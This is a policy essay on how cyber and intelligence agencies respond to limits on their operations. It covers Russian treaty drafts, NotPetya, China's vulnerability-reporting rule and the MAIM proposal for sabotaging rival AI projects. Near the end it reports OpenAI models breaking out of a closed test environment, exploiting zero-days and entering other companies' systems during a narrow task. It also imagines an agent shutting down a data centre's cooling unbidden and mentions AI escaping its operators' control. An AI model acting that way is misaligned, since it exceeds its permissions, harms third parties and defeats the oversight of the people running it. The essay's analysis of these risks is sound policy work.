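These cases suggest that an agency's reaction to a limit depends on whether the agency mainly collects intelligence or mainly disrupts or damages systems. The predictions below are inferences from a few episodes, several of which are known only from anonymous sources.

| Limit | A collector, such as the NSA | A command, such as Cyber Command |
|---|---|---|
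| Peacetime ban on attacking hospitals | Accepts it | Accepts it, because it would rarely want to attack them |
| Ban on sabotaging power grids, even in war | Accepts it if it may still spy on them | Resists it |
| Case-by-case approval of effects operations | Accepts it, because review protects its access | Resists it |
| General duty to disclose zero-days | Resists it, apart from flaws that endanger its own side | Resists it while it depends on the collector's tools |
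| Ban on entering foreign networks without consent, or on keeping access there | Resists it | Resists it |

Few agencies fit either column perfectly. GCHQ ran effects operations for well over a decade before the National Cyber Force existed, and the NSA reportedly helped to make Stuxnet. An agency with both missions will probably judge each limit by which of its own operations it values more. The command would also have less reason to oppose disclosure if it had its own tools and could do most of its work through flaws that owners had failed to patch.

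A collector's support for a ban on sabotage would also be fragile. If other governments treated its foothold in a power company's network as preparation for an attack, the collector would lose its access too and join the command in opposing the ban. Negotiators could keep the collector's support by banning only the act of sabotage and expressly permitting espionage, but intruders could then stay in the network, ready to disable it if the ban collapsed.

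## Russia and China: offensive agencies in states that call for a treaty

Russia and China both ask for a binding treaty on cyber operations while running some of the world's largest offensive services. Their officials almost never argue in public about limits on these operations, though American and British officials sometimes do. If offensive agencies usually block limits, it is unclear why these two governments ask for a treaty. Perhaps their services have less influence over diplomacy than the agency-interest explanation implies, or perhaps the services don't expect a treaty to restrict them much.

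### What Russia's drafts would restrict

A draft convention that Russia published in September 2011 showed that the "information weapons" in its 1998 letter meant much more than malware. The draft defined information war as a conflict in which states might damage computer systems, undermine each other's political, economic and social systems, or run mass psychological campaigns to destabilize a society. It defined an information weapon as any technology or method intended for such a war. Malware that destroys a power station's controls would qualify, and a foreign news site might too, depending on who judged its purpose.

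Governments that joined would promise to limit the spread of information weapons, and not to use hostile propaganda or interfere digitally in each other's internal affairs. Each could manage its own "information space" under its own laws. The draft did not provide for inspections.

In the same month, Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a shorter, voluntary code of conduct. In a chapter on Russian cyber diplomacy in *Governing Cyberspace* (Broeders and van den Berg, 2020), Xymena Kurowska describes how the code changed in 2015. Its sponsors dropped the controversial term "information weapons" and added a promise not to exploit a dominant position in information technology, which few countries besides the United States had.

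### A signals intelligence chief and the treaty

Russia's foreign ministry has been the treaty's public sponsor. Its longtime negotiator, Andrey Krutskikh, chaired the first two UN expert groups. Russia's Security Council, a body of senior officials that advises the president, has also promoted the idea of a treaty, and one of the leading advocates there came from signals intelligence.

Vladislav Sherstyuk ran the signals intelligence department of FAPSI from 1995, according to a European Forum Alpbach conference biography, *Dr. Vladislav P. Sherstyuk*. FAPSI was Russia's counterpart to the NSA, and the FSB later absorbed a critical part of it (Hosaka 2022, *Putin's Counterintelligence State*). Sherstyuk was therefore one of Russia's most senior signals intelligence officials when the foreign minister wrote to the UN in September 1998. He later headed the whole agency and moved to Russia's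 Security Council in 1999.

In March 2009 he gave a speech on Russia's position, which *The New York Times* described that June. His advocacy was roughly comparable to a former NSA director campaigning for cyber arms control. The proposed treaty would ban states from secretly planting malicious code or circuitry that they could activate from afar in a war, which would outlaw access kept for sabotage.

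The reason may have been professional. FAPSI also protected the Russian government's own communications, and Russia relied heavily on imported computers and software. An official who knew both sides of the agency's work could reasonably have concluded that Russia had more to fear from hidden code than it could gain by planting it.

This doesn't show that Sherstyuk originated the treaty or that FAPSI wanted it. The biography lists his posts but not his opinions, and by 2009 FAPSI had been gone for six years. But others in the security establishment also supported a treaty. The Defence Ministry, which includes the GRU, named a UN treaty as one of its aims in a 2011 paper on the armed forces' role in information space. In 2013 the Security Council made it a priority to create the conditions for a UN convention, according to Kurowska. Another of its deputy secretaries, Oleg Khramov, was still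 speaking for Russia on the subject in TASS's *Russia ready to resume cooperation with US on cybersecurity* (2025). No Russian service seems to have publicly opposed a treaty.

### NotPetya

Meanwhile, the GRU was carrying out operations that the drafts would have forbidden. Its officers gained control of the update system for M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. On 27 June 2017 they used the update system to install the NotPetya malware on those companies' computers. NotPetya spread within each network using the stolen NSA exploit EternalBlue and passwords extracted from the machines' memory. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no working way to recover their files.

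The malware could spread from a multinational's office in Ukraine to its systems in other countries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and the malware also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Broeders and van den Berg cite an estimate of roughly $10 billion in damage worldwide. They add that no state was willing to call the operation a violation of international law, which may have led the GRU to conclude that the legal risk was small.

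American prosecutors later charged GRU officers over NotPetya and several other operations. The dates overlap closely with Russia's diplomacy.

| Years | In diplomacy | GRU operation, according to American prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | January: Russia and its partners submit the revised code of conduct | December: power cuts in western Ukraine |
| 2017 | 23 June: the fifth UN expert group ends without a report | 27 June: NotPetya |
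| 2018 | November: Russia wins a vote to open the UN talks to all members | February: attack on the Winter Olympics' computers in South Korea |
| 2021–22 | December: the UN adopts a joint Russian and American resolution | January: malware wipes Ukrainian government computers |

The joint resolution reaffirmed the voluntary norms and left room for binding obligations later. Krutskikh called it a historic moment, according to *Russia’s Cyber Diplomacy* by PIR Center, a Russian research group.

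### Why Moscow asks for a treaty

A treaty might bind Russia's rivals more tightly than Russia. Stewart Baker similarly complains that legal limits would constrain the United States but not its adversaries. Kurowska writes that Moscow modelled its early proposals on the nuclear nonproliferation regime and hoped to offset the West's technical lead. A later Russian policy, which Olejnik summarizes in *Updated Russian technology policy relating to cybersecurity*, reflects the same worry, listing among the threats the use of technological dominance to monopolize markets and deny other states advanced technology.

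This explanation fits 1998 better than recent years. By 2017 the GRU could do as much damage as almost any service in the world, yet Russia kept asking for limits. Prestige may be part of the reason. Kurowska thinks the negotiations restore the great-power status Russia has wanted since the early 1990s, whether or not they produce a treaty.

Alternatively, the services may expect to ignore whatever their government signs. In *International information security is a way to peace, not war*, Lyukmanov (2023), the foreign ministry's chief official for information security, dismissed accusations of Russian hacking as lacking hard evidence, six years after NotPetya. A government that denies every operation can sign a ban and keep denying, more easily if the treaty has no inspections. The Soviet Union did much the same with biological weapons. But no cyber treaty existed for the GRU's operations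 to break. They show that Russia disregarded a voluntary norm it had endorsed, which is weaker evidence of how it would treat a binding one.

The drafts best support a third reading, that the treaty would help the services control information at home. Kurowska explains that Russia wants to control online content because it regards online dissent as a threat to the state. A 2019 law requires Russian telecom companies to install equipment that can route traffic through exchange points the state approves or manages. A treaty that recognized each government's right to run its own information space would make such laws easier to defend abroad. Just Security likewise describes Russia's many proposals and agreements between 2000 and 2022 as international offshoots of domestic policy.

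The FSB would gain from this because it also polices dissent, while the GRU has no comparable domestic role and would only lose. An offensive agency could therefore support a treaty out of self-interest if the treaty helped it with another of its jobs.

The readings are compatible, but domestic control probably explains the most. Western governments disliked the restrictions on content more than anything else in the proposals, and if Russia had mainly wanted to stop American sabotage, it could have dropped them to win signatures. It softened some of the wording in 2015 but kept the core of the restrictions.

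### China's 48-hour rule

For China, a domestic regulation matters more than treaty drafts. Since 1 September 2021, it has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that researchers may not publish details of a flaw before a repair is available unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry, and may not release code that demonstrates an attack. They also may not share details with foreign organizations other than the maker, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which finds that China has not since amended the regulation.

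In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into a vast number of programs, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

Unlike the VEP, China's rule requires companies to report security flaws to the state, which learns of them before the public does. The rule does not restrict the intelligence services and may give them new tools.

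The regulation gives the Ministry of State Security (MSS) no formal role. The law firm Han Kun lists three supervisors: the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. But Cary and Del Rosso traced an indirect route by which vulnerability reports reach the MSS. The industry ministry must pass reports to CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team, which shares the contents of its database, CNVD, with partner organizations. These include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau and a military contractor that has been linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. In an interview with The World (2024), one of the two researchers compared this to making American companies report flaws to CISA, the civilian cyber agency, and then telling the CIA and the NSA to partner with CISA on the database.

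The MSS also receives flaws more directly, through a second database that it runs, CNNVD. According to The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities*, an official graphic encourages companies to share their flaws with CNNVD as well. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 companies that had signed up as CNNVD's technical supporters by 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 flaw researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Across all tiers, the quotas add up to at least 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. These totals assume that every company meets its quota, which outsiders cannot check.

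There is good evidence that MSS offices can receive reported flaws, but less evidence of what they do with them. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concludes in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days, though it had less than a year of data. Nobody has publicly traced a particular flaw from a company's report under the rule to an MSS operation, and foreigners cannot log in to the ministry's platform.

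The rule could also help defenders, because security companies that saw the reports could start detecting attacks before a fix was ready. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge this but cite American data from 2018 and 2019 in which makers fixed flaws nine days after learning of them. A government told of a flaw on the second day would have about a week before the fix, which is little time to protect a country's private networks but may be enough to break into a single chosen target.

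### The publication delays

The best-known evidence of MSS interference predates the rule. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared how quickly CNNVD and its American counterpart, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), listed 17,940 flaws that were already public. CNNVD was usually faster, taking 13 days on average while the NVD took 33. But Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* focuses on 268 exceptions, which the NVD listed within six days and CNNVD took more than 28 days to list. About 43 percent of these were high-severity, compared with a third of all flaws.

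In two notable cases, CNNVD took 57 days to list a Microsoft Office flaw that a suspected Chinese group was using at the time, and 236 days to list a backdoor in Android phone software that sent users' text messages and contacts to a server in China.

The company also examined 32 flaws exploited by malware that Chinese state groups used. The NVD had listed 31 of them first (97 percent), although CNNVD was first for 43 percent of flaws in general. This is weaker evidence of deliberate delay than it appears, because the report found that the NVD was also first for 11 of 13 flaws (85 percent) used by a group linked to the NSA. With samples this small, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in five. The NVD is probably quick to list the flaws that skilled hackers favor, whoever the hackers work for. CNNVD also listed 30 of the 32 within six days of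 disclosure, which would have given Chinese operators very little extra time.

Stronger evidence came in early 2018, when the company looked again and found that someone had backdated the publication of 267 of the 268 exceptions, by 57 days on average. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports the same change to 72 of 75 more recent slow entries that the company had never identified in public, but to none in a sample of ordinary entries. Someone had evidently searched for the delays and erased them. The company took this as tacit confirmation that the MSS had been evaluating flaws for use in operations. The changes show a wish to hide the delays, but an office that was merely slow, and run by a secretive ministry, might have done the same.

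The altered dates also make later studies harder to interpret. *Red Vulns Rising*, by Edwards, finds that CNNVD now largely mirrors the international catalogue of flaws, known as CVE, and publishes within a week of it 84 percent of the time. But Edwards relies on the dates the database gives, and neither Chinese database has an accessible record of changes. CNVD is slower. *A Comparative Analysis of NVD, JVNDB and CNVD* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that it was 4 to 37 days behind the NVD for the middle half of the flaws that both listed. Lin and colleagues say that an evaluation centre tied to the MSS runs CNVD, but Edwards, like Cary and Del Rosso, says that CNCERT/CC does. If they are right, long delays also occur in a database that the MSS does not run, so a delay alone is poor evidence of MSS involvement.

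Some information disappeared from public view around the time of the rule. CNVD had published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020 but published only ten in 2022. Entries with no match in the international catalogue also became rarer in both databases, though in CNNVD the decline began almost a year before the rule. Edwards thinks the authorities may be withholding some flaws, but that better matching and software unknown in the West probably explain part of the pattern. The rule has not stopped flaws in Chinese companies' products from reaching the international catalogue, however. Mosk counted 2,099 such flaws published in the year to September 2026 and found 94 percent of them in the catalogue, though he could not count unpublished flaws.

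The MSS can also operate without secret flaws. The *APT40 Advisory*, which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) issued with foreign partners, describes an MSS-linked group that exploits new flaws, including the one in Log4j, within hours or days of their public release.

The Russian government's vulnerability database is a partial contrast. Recorded Future's *Pavlov's Digital House* judged it slow, incomplete and probably meant to support state control over technology companies and users. In 2018 it contained only about a tenth of known flaws, but 61 percent of those that Russian state hackers had used. If the government were leaving flaws out to conceal them, the database would be expected to contain a smaller share of the ones its hackers used.

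### Sovereignty at the UN and silence at home

China tells the UN that every state should govern its own part of the internet, a position it calls cyber sovereignty. EU Cyber Direct, a European research project, says China has consistently supported a treaty and been cautious about the law of armed conflict. In 2020 China proposed a data security initiative under which states would oppose mass surveillance of other states. This would restrict the core work of a signals intelligence agency, yet Salt Typhoon's intrusions into American telephone companies came after the proposal.

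Cyber sovereignty also supports the 48-hour rule, since a government that claims authority over its networks can extend that claim to the flaws found in them. The principle therefore gives the MSS definite powers within China, but the obligations it would impose on the agency abroad are still proposals.

It isn't known whether the MSS pressed for either policy. Three other bodies wrote the rule, and Cary and Del Rosso see signs of friction, because compulsory reports to the industry ministry undercut the voluntary databases, including the MSS's own. A dominant MSS might have had the reports sent directly to itself, but it might equally have preferred an intermediary more acceptable to foreign companies. *The PLA's Cyber Operations Go Dark* (Uren, 2024) discusses the MSS's rise as a hacking force and the reorganization of the military's cyber units, but these changes are not evidence of what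 officials advised about a treaty.

The Russian record is just as thin. It contains official posts, speeches and policy papers, but no insider's account like John Bolton's memoir or Ash Carter's essay. Senior GRU officers may have objected to the drafts written since 1998 without outsiders learning of it.

### Refusing to sign and failing to comply

The promises the two governments have made are more informative than their proposals. In May 2015 Russia and China signed an agreement not to carry out computer attacks on each other. In 2017 a suspected Chinese group used the Microsoft Office flaw against analysts at financial firms in Russia and Central Asia, and in 2022 the Israeli security company Check Point reported Chinese espionage against Russian defence research institutes. If these attributions are right, Chinese hackers kept breaking into Russian networks after their government had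 promised restraint. Beijing could answer that spying is not an attack. That defence would be harder to apply to its 2015 understanding with Washington on commercial theft, which a senior NSA official later said China had broken.

Russia has also refused to sign the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, because one article lets investigators reach certain data stored in another member state without asking its government. In 2000 FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, captured their passwords and copied files from computers in Russia. The FSB, Russia's security service, put its complaint on record in 2002 by opening a criminal case against one of the agents. It objected to foreigners entering Russian computers, not to limits on what Russians could do abroad.

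In Russia and China, resistance to limits on foreign operations is easier to see in what the services do after a promise than in any refusal to make one. Moscow's firmest refusal concerned a treaty that would have given foreigners access. But a broken promise is weaker evidence of agency influence than an open objection, because the operation that broke it may have come from a president's order as easily as from the service's own wishes. The United States probably differs because Pentagon lawyers have to apply any rule it accepts to the next operation, which gives a command that dislikes the rule good reason to fight it during the drafting. A Russian or Chinese service that expects no such review can leave the drafting to the diplomats.

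## Sabotage of rival AI projects as a mission for cyber agencies

The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet to slow a weapons programme before it produced a weapon. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects in the same way. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time.

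The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might design weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed. They probably can, because AI projects are hard to protect. A government that understands this will expect sabotage before it reaches its goal, and may decide not to try to build superintelligence.

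Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

Despite the name, MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of an AI race, includes the nuclear case for comparison. Let *V* be the value of total victory, *D* the damage from retaliation, *I* the cost of the attempt, and π the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can respond. A first strike breaks even when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, so it is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

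*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 102. With a one-in-ten chance, the prize must exceed 910. Well-protected nuclear forces keep the chance of success low, so both sides can safely wait. Under the model's assumptions about the AI race, waiting is no longer safe, because the loser has nothing left to retaliate with and shares the disaster if the winner loses control.

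In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that MAIM means acting first and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. An agency with this mission would have to discover a dangerous project, and be ready to disable it, before the project succeeded.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible actions by severity so that each side can recognize a warning before the next step. The last column is an inference from how the US government divides such work.

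| Step | Their examples | Who would probably do it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a laboratory's messages, entering its staff's devices | NSA, CIA |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly degrading its training, making chips fail more often | Cyber Command, NSA, CIA |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupting data centres or their power supply, deleting code | Cyber Command |
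| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants | Air and missile forces |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening unrelated assets | The armed forces as a whole |

Stealing a model counts as covert sabotage on the ladder, although copying files is normally espionage. A defender of the proposal, commenting on a critical article, explained that theft narrows the gap between the two states. A SIGINT agency could therefore copy a model, thinking it was only spying, and be a step higher on the ladder than it realized.

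The authors deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities and say they are describing incentives that already exist. But they recommend expanding the "arsenal" of cyberattacks that could disable AI projects, partly so that governments need not resort to missiles. A government can follow that advice without attacking anyone, but it would still need an agency to prepare the attacks.

### What the threat depends on

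A government must be able to see what its rival is doing, and the rival's project must remain vulnerable. The rival also needs to know which activities would provoke sabotage and believe that it would follow.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to maintain these conditions deliberately. They favour understandings against fortifying large data centres, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the superpowers limited missile defences and so kept each side vulnerable to the other. They also recommend that AI developers protect their secrets against well-financed terrorists, but not against the top-priority programmes of the most capable states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that this range is narrow, because security has to be strong enough to keep advanced AI from non-state groups but weak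 enough for foreign governments to follow the work and sabotage it.

That would be awkward for the NSA, which also has a defensive mission. Its staff would have to either deliberately leave American laboratories open to sabotage by Chinese cyber agencies, or protect the laboratories fully and weaken the mutual vulnerability that the scheme needs.

### What an agency would have to do

If the United States adopted this policy towards a leading Chinese laboratory, the NSA would need standing access to the laboratory's internal messages, its researchers' phones and the systems that run its data centres. Operators would have to gain that access long before a crisis and keep renewing it.

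They would also need a stock of undisclosed software flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single zero-day in Slack, a workplace messaging program, or in the iPhone is enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. American laboratories use such products too, so keeping the flaw secret would leave them exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest measuring deterrence by the "number of critical zero-days that could maim a major AI project". An agency judged by that number would have a new argument for keeping such a flaw secret whenever the VEP's review board considered disclosing it.

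The agency would also want delegated authority, because a recursion might leave little time for departments to debate. The 2018 defence act might not provide that authority, since it applies only when there is a campaign of cyberattacks, and training a model is not an attack. A president might approve a sabotage campaign in advance on some other basis, but would probably want to decide personally on any physical strike.

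Hendrycks and colleagues treat preparing the cyberattacks as a well-defined technical problem, but they class spying on rival projects and setting thresholds as "wicked" problems, which have no clear boundaries or final solution. An agency's analysts would face that difficulty when judging how advanced the rival was.

For example, the NSA might learn that the Chinese laboratory had assigned thousands of AI agents to research, while people still approved every major experiment. Six months later, people might approve only the most expensive ones. Neither arrangement is fully autonomous research, but the second is closer to it, and analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to recommend sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, notes that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model may also improve considerably after its main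 training. Even an agency that read the developers' messages would therefore be relying on predictions that could be wrong.

### One agency for the warning and the response

The same organization would probably supply the warning and carry out the sabotage. Under the American "dual hat" arrangement, one officer leads both the NSA, which would collect most of the electronic evidence, and Cyber Command, which would prepare many of the attacks. Splitting the two posts would not fully separate the tasks, because an agency may need the same network access to sabotage a training run as to monitor it.

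An agency whose budget and authority depended on the threat would have a motive to interpret unclear evidence in the most alarming way. Ministers could not easily check its interpretation, because outside experts would not be allowed to see the intercepted messages. Officials might exaggerate without meaning to, especially if they feared being blamed for missing a rival's breakthrough more than being blamed for a needless attack.

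But the usual conflict between collecting intelligence and disrupting systems would give agencies a reason to delay sabotage. After a failed training run, the laboratory might search its network and find the intruders. The agency would then lose its view of the project just when the president wanted to know whether the sabotage had worked. SIGINT officers could therefore argue repeatedly for waiting another month.

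It isn't clear which tendency would be stronger. A government could reduce both by asking a separate body to judge how advanced the rival was. The Commerce Department's AI testing institute, for instance, already examines advanced models and would gain nothing from a sabotage campaign. But its staff would depend on the NSA for most of the evidence, including evidence about whether an attack had succeeded.

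### How long sabotage would delay a project

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined state. Developers monitor a model closely during training and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. If a laboratory noticed the damage after three weeks, it would lose roughly three weeks of work, plus the time to find the cause. Damaging the hardware might set it back further, but Abecassis estimates that even Stuxnet affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

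Foreign sabotage of the power supply might also achieve less than expected, because data centres can run on backup generators. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could quickly cut electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. It reports that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

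Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises in which players act as governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued developing AI, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which hacking, or even physical strikes, stopped AI development altogether. He notes that the sample is small and that the results reflect what the players and organizers thought plausible.

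Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government that halts its own project loses about as much as it would to sabotage, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack fails. To change that calculation, a rival would have to threaten something else the government values. Abecassis thinks this would make the threat stronger but much more dangerous.

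Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop the project. The target has to spend money on protection rather than research, and it may choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignores repeated warnings and fortifies its data centres, other governments learn something about its intentions.

Their reply is reasonable, but a few months' delay helps only if governments use the time, for example to negotiate. The agency could also lose its access after each attack, so it would need to keep finding new ways in, and this would probably get harder as the laboratory became more alert.

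### Better security and the physical options

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see some promise in carefully designed deterrence. But they warn that if better security made AI projects resistant to cyberattack, only physical threats would remain, and those are much less stable.

Hendrycks and colleagues think full protection is impractical. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most laboratories in 2025 as remarkably lax, and argued that fixing it would slow a company in the race.

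Moving underground is a costly defence against missiles, but a company can make its networks harder to enter without doing so. The most likely targets of sabotage also own some of the best tools for finding software flaws. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports a US official's account of the government's test of Anthropic's model on its own classified systems. Even closely guarded networks evidently have flaws that let intruders in, but an owner with such a model may find them first.

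Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it gave up hope of covertly disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They think AI races in general carry this danger, and that MAIM would reduce it by keeping the projects visible and vulnerable. If they are right, a government could become more likely to use force when its intelligence agency loses access to a rival laboratory.

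### Vague red lines and doubtful threats

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI development with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable and usually visible in time to respond. AI research advances gradually, and each step may seem too small to justify an attack. Each government can also convince itself that its rival is not about to achieve dominance.

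Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a clear enough line. Abecassis worries that a recursion might finish within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months or years, which would leave time to intervene. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it must be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid.

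That example is weaker than it looks, because China and Russia may not have wanted to black out the United States in peacetime, despite what the generals said. The vague threat also did not stop Volt Typhoon from entering American utilities. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same nuclear policy as an argument against MAIM. If a cyberattack on American infrastructure might bring nuclear retaliation, China's leaders could decide that sabotaging an American data centre is too dangerous, and American leaders could dismiss Chinese threats of sabotage as a bluff.

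Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could persuade a rival to accept inspections, which would make the lines easier to monitor. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a credible threat. He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would restrict a great deal of harmless AI work, but intelligence agencies could monitor it more easily. Analysts can find a large building with an unusual power supply in satellite photographs, but they may never be sure how much of a laboratory's research its AI does alone.

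### What governments have publicly assigned

By early December 2026, no government had publicly assigned an agency to sabotage rival AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja write that spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is already the "mandate" of intelligence agencies and cyber commands. That is fair as a general description, and the NSA very likely takes an interest in China's leading laboratories. But they cite no order or operation directed at an AI project.

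The public American documents deal with problems other than sabotaging rival AI projects. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that Trump's August memorandum lets private firms attack foreign criminal groups. That category does not include a Chinese company training a powerful model. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, calls for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI systems by threatening attackers with sanctions and diplomatic consequences, and says this would fill a significant gap. Such a strategy is nearly the opposite of MAIM, in which the United States would accept that its own projects are open to sabotage.

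Agencies could still have such a mission in secret. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why nobody could yet see sabotage, or threats of it, aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Governments may not have considered the danger serious enough. Another possible answer is that good covert sabotage would be hard to notice because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the outcome of a training run is difficult to predict even when the software has no bugs. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence about declared policy than about what agencies do.

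### AI in the agencies' own operations

The agencies' own use of AI is better documented. Cyber Command received its first dedicated money for AI programmes in 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, said the command was building systems that let operators switch between models, including Chinese ones that anyone can download. He wants AI to speed up operations and sort through large volumes of intelligence. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make their models and other technology available on classified networks.

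The NSA had access to Mythos by April. In June the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to help the agency use it. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, presented this as offensive use, but Сизов (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, noted that it was unclear whether the model was involved in live hacking. In August Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, wrote that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks. If confirmed, this would settle the question, but it is a second-hand report in the Russian trade press.

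AI models have become capable enough to matter in cyber operations. Until mid-2025, leading models solved almost none of the expert-level hacking challenges set by the security firm Irregular, but by late that autumn they solved about 60 percent, according to an earlier Just Security article. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a China-linked group had used its Claude model for espionage with very little human input. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists among current trends AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack largely by themselves.

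Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, had reached a similar conclusion in theory by 2020. He went through the steps of an offensive operation that Rob Joyce of the NSA had described in a 2016 talk, and found that AI could help with each one. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, he says that Mythos makes this conclusion far more robust. In a mission to sabotage rival AI projects, AI might help most with the slow work of finding new flaws and regaining lost access.

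Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, however, argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not always more effective, because models may use generic tools or clumsy tactics that defenders easily notice. Its claim that AI struggles with creativity looks dated after the past year's progress. Its concern about detection is more persuasive, since covert sabotage fails if the targeted laboratory notices it. GAO also finds that AI helps defenders monitor their networks and discover flaws in their own code.

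Unpredictable AI agents would be especially dangerous in a scheme that relies on recognizable steps. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models meant to stay inside a closed test environment exploited several zero-days and broke into other companies' systems while pursuing a narrow test task. If a US agency sent a similar agent to watch a Chinese laboratory and it shut down a data centre's cooling instead, Chinese leaders would see an open cyberattack, even though nobody in Washington had ordered one. Novotny says Cyber Command would never release a tool without human oversight, and that existing military rules already protect places such as hospitals and schools. The command is still testing how much oversight its operators need.

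## Whether these agencies would resist an AI agreement

No government has publicly told an agency to sabotage rival AI projects, so nobody has yet seen an agency defend that mission in a negotiation. Any forecast must rely on how agencies behaved when governments discussed limits on cyber operations, on a few cases from nuclear arms control, and on what the United States and China have discussed so far.

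Most proposals resemble one of three agreements. A no-sabotage pledge would commit states not to sabotage each other's AI facilities. A training cap would limit the computing power used in the largest training runs, and states would check each other's compliance through inspections and national technical means such as satellites. A hacking-model limit would restrict AI models that are very good at breaking into computers.

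### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and a Communist Party foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a military or intelligence service. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

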